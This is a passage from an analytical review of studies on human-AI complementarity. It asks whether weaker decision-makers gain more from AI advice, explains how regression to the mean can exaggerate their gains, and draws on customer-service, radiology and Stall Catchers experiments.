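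*Beyond Accuracy* also tests for individual synergy, using the four AIs that were 66% accurate. The researchers used a logistic regression to relate the AUC to whether each participant beat both baselines. The coefficient, in log-odds, was 3.95 (standard error 1.32, p = 0.003). Going from an AUC of 0.50 to 0.99 multiplies the odds of beating both baselines by about 7, although the data are compatible with anything from 2 to 25. A second regression, of each person's CE_i on the AUC, gave a coefficient of 0.20 (standard error 0.04), which corresponds to the difference of about 10 points reported earlier.

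The paper gives these coefficients but not the number of people who succeeded, which we can estimate from the averages and standard deviations of the final scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 53% of participants would have beaten the AI's 66% in the group with useless confidence, and about 61%, 82% and 87% in the other three. The true percentages may be a little lower, since participants also had to beat their own first answers.

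Chance strongly affects the lowest of these figures. A person whose true accuracy with the AI is 66% will get more than 66 out of 100 trials right about 46% of the time. The estimated 53% is therefore close to what we would see if nobody in that group had truly gained or lost. Someone with a true accuracy of 63% still has a 23% chance of appearing to succeed, and someone with a true accuracy of 69% has a 30% chance of appearing to fail.

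However, luck can't easily explain the trend. Everyone answered the same number of trials, and random assignment made the groups comparable. Misclassifying people in both directions tends to pull high and low shares towards the middle, so it probably makes the groups look more alike than they are. Participants who worked with the most informative of the four AIs scored an average of 12 points above it, more than twice the standard error of one person's score, so most of them probably did beat both baselines.

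Participants were randomly assigned to an AI, so the 11-point difference in final accuracy between the first and fourth groups came from the AI. An estimate of κ therefore describes a person working with a particular AI. Each participant in both studies used only one AI, so neither study can show whether the people who did best with one AI would also do best with another.

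## Whether weaker decision-makers gain more than stronger ones

Managers usually know more about how well people do a task alone than about how well they work with an AI, and these may be different abilities. If people's unaided skill predicted how much they gain from an AI, managers could give its help to those who would benefit most. Unaided skill also matters for the selection effect, which arises only if weaker people tend to follow the AI and stronger people tend to ignore it.

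A larger gain for weaker people does not prove that they follow the AI more. Suppose everyone replaces their own answer with the AI's on the same share of cases, w, picked at random. Then:

gain over solo score = w × (AI score − solo score)

If the AI scores 75 and w is 40%, a person who scores 50 alone gains 10 points, a person who scores 70 gains 2, and a person who scores 90 loses 6. The weakest person gains most, although all three treat the advice the same way and nobody beats both their own score alone and the AI's score. Researchers therefore have to measure separately who follows the advice and who gains from it.

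### Who follows the advice

In the largest recent field trial, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), weaker workers used the AI about twice as often as stronger ones. The trial covered 5,940 customer-service agents at the online retailer Alibaba for four weeks in early 2024. About half of the agents, chosen at random, saw a language model's diagnosis of each customer's problem and a proposed solution, which they could send, edit or ignore. The fifth of agents with the lowest average customer ratings before the trial used the AI's text in 39% of their chats, and the fifth with the highest ratings used it in 18%.

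The strongest agents used a smaller share of the AI's suggestions than the weakest agents did, but they were hardly more selective about which ones they used. They used 19.7% of the suggestions that matched the problem category recorded at the end of the chat and 15.5% of those that did not. The weakest agents used 40.4% and 37.0%, respectively.

An earlier study of similar work, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), found no such difference in use. It examined a software company that gave its support agents suggested replies from a language model in 2020 and 2021. Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average, and the share was similar at all skill levels. Agents with more than a year's experience at first followed 30% of suggestions, compared with 37% among the newest agents, but the two groups converged within five months.

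Research on advice gives reasons to expect both patterns. Baines and colleagues conclude from their review that people use advice more when the adviser has more expertise than they do, which would produce the selection effect. They also find that overconfident people ask for less advice, and some overconfident people are unskilled. In some experiments reviewed by Steyvers and Kumar, people who never learned the correct answers judged an AI's reliability by comparing its answers with their own on cases where they felt sure. People who know little about the task have few cases they can use this way.

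Experts may also distrust advice because it comes from an AI. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which human experts wrote all the advice on a set of chest X-rays, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label, but physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. Such distrust can leave errors uncorrected. In four of the clinical studies analysed by Campagner and colleagues, clinicians rejected most of the AI's right answers when their own first answer was wrong.

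The experiment by Inkpen and colleagues shows how people of different skill respond to an AI of known accuracy. The 58 participants were players of Stall Catchers, an online game where volunteers help Alzheimer's research by judging whether blood in a mouse's brain is flowing or stalled. They judged 40 videos alone, practised with the AI, and then judged another 40 with its recommendations. The AI's accuracy was always 75%.

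A person who ignored the AI would agree with its right answers about as often as they were right on their own, and with its wrong answers about as often as they were wrong. The table compares this benchmark with how often participants agreed with the AI.

| Group | Solo accuracy | Agreed when AI was right | If they ignored it | Agreed when AI was wrong | If they ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
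| Weak (16 people) | 51% | 77% | 51% | 64% | 49% |
| Middle (33 people) | 68% | 77% | 68% | 40% | 32% |
| Strong (9 people) | 88% | 91% | 88% | 20% | 12% |

Weak participants shifted their answers a long way towards the AI's, and they accepted nearly two-thirds of its wrong answers. Strong participants answered much as they would have alone. This looks like the selection effect, except that the weak group only partly copied the AI. They scored 67%, but would have scored 75% if they had copied every answer.

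The six people who reported ignoring the AI were all in the middle group, and four of them did worse than before. Participants whose accuracy rose were also more likely than those whose accuracy fell to rate the AI's performance above their own (16 of 30, compared with 1 of 11).

Weak decision-makers also miss the most potential gain from ordinary AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* compares such advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person makes the decision when their answers differ. Ordinary advice improved accuracy at every level of skill. The alternative procedure improved it further, by 8 percentage points for the weakest third of people, 3.2 for the middle third and 1.9 for the strongest. Some of this extra gain comes from the second person, but the procedure also spares weak decision-makers from having to decide when to trust the AI.

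### How luck exaggerates the gains of the weak

Many studies group people by their solo scores and then report how much each group gained over those same scores. This exaggerates the benefit to weaker decision-makers because of regression to the mean. People whose scores were low or high partly through luck tend to score closer to the average the next time, with or without help.

Suppose everyone in a large group has a true accuracy of 70% and takes a test of 20 cases. About 23% of them will get 12 or fewer right, with an average score of 56%. Another 24% will get 16 or more right, with an average of 83%. If everyone then takes a second test with an AI that has no effect, both groups will average 70%. The AI will seem to have raised the low scorers by 14 points and lowered the high scorers by 13.

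People in real groups differ in skill, so only part of the gap between high and low scorers is luck. If half of the variance in scores reflects real differences, the earlier formula for estimated ability predicts that people who scored 50% in a group averaging 70% will average 60% on a retest without help. If they took the retest with an AI instead, it would appear to have given them 10 percentage points that they would have gained without it.

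The remedy is to rank people on one set of cases and measure their gain on another. In the example, the experimenter would use the first 20 cases only for ranking, then compare solo and assisted scores on new cases. Both groups would average 70% in both conditions, so the apparent gain and loss would disappear. A human-first design does not solve the problem by itself, because someone with unlucky first answers has more errors for the AI to correct.

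Yu and colleagues used this remedy in their study of 140 radiologists. For each X-ray that a radiologist read alone, they measured the radiologist's skill on the other X-rays. They also repeated the analysis without separating the cases, to see how much difference the separation made. The table shows the improvement in average error, on a 100-point scale, for five levels of error without the AI.

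| Error without the AI | Improvement, same cases | Improvement, separate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Second lowest | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Second highest | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Highest | 0.4 | −0.4 |

When the same cases were used to calculate both radiologists' error without the AI and their improvement with it, each extra point of error seemed to add about 0.3 points of improvement, and the result was highly statistically significant. The best radiologists seemed clearly worse off with the AI. When separate cases were used for the two calculations, neither the relationship nor the harm to the best radiologists was statistically significant.

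Separating the cases leaves a smaller bias in the opposite direction. Luck still makes some people look more or less skilled than they are, which makes any real relationship between skill and gain look weaker. Yu and colleagues corrected for this too, and still found that solo skill did not reliably predict who gained. Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict it either.

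The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered much more. When the prediction was within 20 points of the correct probability, the AI reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, the AI increased their error by 17 points. Such large mistakes were rare, but radiologists often failed to catch them.

### Recent trials

Researchers can also avoid regression to the mean by grouping people according to something other than a test score. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomized experiment that grouped participants by education. They had to work out the root cause of a problem and write a response, with or without an AI assistant.

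Without the AI, 49.5% of the less educated participants and 64.7% of the more educated found the root cause. With the AI, 84.1% and 88.1% did. The less educated group gained about 35 percentage points and the more educated group about 23, a statistically significant difference. The less educated group's gains in writing quality and content quality were also larger, each by nearly 0.4 standard deviations.

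However, the two groups benefited about equally relative to their room for improvement. The share who missed the root cause fell by 69% in the less educated group and by 66% in the more educated group. The formula for random copying gives these reductions if both groups followed a nearly perfect AI about two-thirds of the time. The AI narrowed the gap, but less educated people did not necessarily rely on it more.

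In a learning task, by contrast, neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would gain from using AI. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned participants to study a technical subject with either traditional resources or a language model. The language model raised average performance, but individual gains depended on "AI interaction competence", the ability to draw out, filter and check the model's answers. People with little of this competence gained little or even did worse. This fits Riedl and Weidmann's finding that working with an AI is a partly separate ability.

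The Alibaba trial reports the largest differences by skill, but regression to the mean probably accounts for part of them. The table shows customer ratings, on a 1-to-5 scale, for agents who had access to the AI.

| Agents by earlier rating | Before the trial | During the trial | Change | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
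| Middle fifth | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | 3.64 | 3.67 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Strongest fifth | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.16 | −0.28 |

Ni and colleagues ranked agents by their ratings from the four weeks before the trial and measured change from those same ratings. The average agent had only about 37 ratings in that period, so the standard error of one agent's average was about 0.3 points, and larger for agents with fewer ratings. Some agents in the weakest fifth had therefore just had an unlucky month, and their ratings would have recovered anyway. All the agents also had less than a year's experience, and the weakest may have been learning fastest.

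A comparison with unassisted agents in the same fifth would remove both problems, since those agents would recover and learn too. But the published model appears to adjust only for changes over time that affect all five groups equally, and its estimates closely follow the raw changes in the table. The estimates also imply that using the AI in every chat would raise the weakest agents' ratings by 2.14 points, to about 4.3, well above what the strongest agents achieved without it. That is hard to believe, because the AI raised ratings by only 0.04 points on average across all agents with access.

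Some independent evidence also suggests that the AI harmed the strongest agents. Their customers were 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem within three days. The researchers also estimate that using the AI made these agents slower to reply later in the chat, and that they spent more time in other customers' chats. The researchers suggest that the AI disrupted an efficient routine.

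The difference in how often weak and strong agents used the AI is better supported than the difference in their gains. Luck in the earlier ratings would put some agents in the wrong group, but this would tend to hide a difference in use rather than create one.

### The studies behind the common view

The belief that AI helps weaker workers most comes in large part from a study of customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In a 2023 working paper, they reported that agents with the AI resolved 14% more issues per hour on average, and that novices and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more. In a later version, based on 5,172 agents, the average increase was 15%, with an increase of 36% for the least skilled fifth and none for the most skilled fifth. With the AI, the most skilled agents also resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

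Legge (2025), in an explainer for Stanford's business school, presents this study as an example of complementarity. The study shows only augmentation, because nobody measured how many issues the AI would have resolved alone. The AI was not designed to work alone, and it made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats.

The researchers tried to account for regression to the mean, but they did not use separate data to rank agents and to measure their gains. They ranked agents on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction, averaged over three months to reduce the effect of luck. They then divided agents into three skill groups and plotted each group's productivity over time. Productivity rose in all three groups after the AI was introduced, whereas regression to the mean alone would have made the strongest group decline. The whole result is therefore unlikely to be an artefact, but luck could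 still have widened the difference in gains between weak and strong agents.

Their results by experience are more convincing, because time in the job is not a noisy measure, as a test score is. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues per hour with the AI, while agents with more than a year's experience gained nothing. New agents improve quickly anyway, so the researchers adjusted for the normal effect of experience. Agents who had used the AI for two months did as well as agents without it who had worked there for more than six months.

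Some of this gain seems to have come from learning. During AI outages, agents who had used the AI for several months still finished chats faster than before they had it. The improvement appeared mainly among those who had followed its suggestions closely. Outages were rare and may have affected unusual chats, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If agents do learn from the AI, their solo scores rise, and a baseline measured before they had it becomes too low.

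The Stall Catchers experiment includes the AI's accuracy on its own, which the customer-support studies lack. Solo and assisted accuracy were 51% and 67% in the weak group, 68% and 74% in the middle group, and 88% in both conditions in the strong group. With assistance, the weak group still averaged 8 points below the AI, while the middle group was about level with it. The weak group therefore gained the most over its solo score but fell furthest short of the higher of its solo score and the AI's.

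Inkpen and colleagues grouped people by the same solo scores they used to measure the gains. They report a correlation of −0.59 between solo accuracy and gain. Even if the AI had helped everyone equally, chance would have produced a correlation of about −0.4, judging from the spread of the scores and the 40 videos in each test.

A rough correction is possible because participants had also judged 20 practice videos alone. The weak group scored 53% on those videos and the strong group scored 83%. Measured from these practice scores, the weak group gained 14 points instead of 16, and the strong group gained 5 points instead of none, so the gap between their gains shrinks from 16 points to 9. The weak group's gain is still well beyond chance, but the strong group's could be luck because that group has only nine people.

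The practice scores also suggest a different reading of how the strong group used advice. If the group's true solo accuracy was 83%, its members agreed with the AI's right answers 8 points more often than they would have by ignoring it, and with its wrong answers only 3 points more often. That would mean they judged the advice well rather than disregarding it. The sample is too small to tell which explanation is correct.

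Thirteen of the 33 people in the middle group (39%) beat both their solo score and the AI. This is weak evidence of individual synergy, because people whose true accuracy with help merely equalled the AI's 75% would score above it about 44% of the time by luck. The most promising results came from an AI that caught 95% of stalled vessels but often raised false alarms. Participants recognized flowing vessels better than stalled ones, so they could reject many of these false alarms. Six of the eight middle-group participants who worked with this AI beat both baselines, compared with seven of the 25 who worked with the other two versions, which were equally accurate overall.

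### Where tasks differ

Weaker decision-makers seem to improve most over their solo scores when the AI performs much better than they do and they can use its advice directly, as in the root-cause task and customer support. The AI in the radiologist study had performed about as well as board-certified radiologists in earlier tests, so most of the weaker radiologists had less to gain by following it, and its mistakes could cancel part of that gain.

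Small medical studies often report that less experienced readers gain most from AI help, but these results can be unreliable. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, AI help raised the number of correct diagnoses from 181 to 188 out of 240, and radiologists with little experience improved most. The overall increase was not statistically significant, and seven extra correct diagnoses are too few to compare gains reliably across experience levels.

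AI help does not necessarily bring weaker decision-makers up to the level of stronger ones. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, which pooled results from many studies, found that junior doctors using AI were less accurate than senior doctors using it, though the difference was significant only after adjusting for the type of scan. Yu and colleagues likewise found that radiologists who did better without the AI still did better with it.

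Dividing work between people and AI can also favour stronger workers. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the economic evidence, describes an experiment with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers. An AI chatbot handled routine work and filtered out customers who were not interested. Skilled agents benefited more, while less skilled agents took longer because the remaining customers were harder to deal with and the AI did not help with them.

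The evidence supports a weaker version of the assumption behind the selection effect. Less skilled people often follow an AI more, but they follow only some of its advice and accept many of its mistakes. Skilled people sometimes follow it too, and in customer support they sometimes did worse with it. This imperfect sorting can still raise a group's average, but the gain shrinks as AIs outperform more of the experts.
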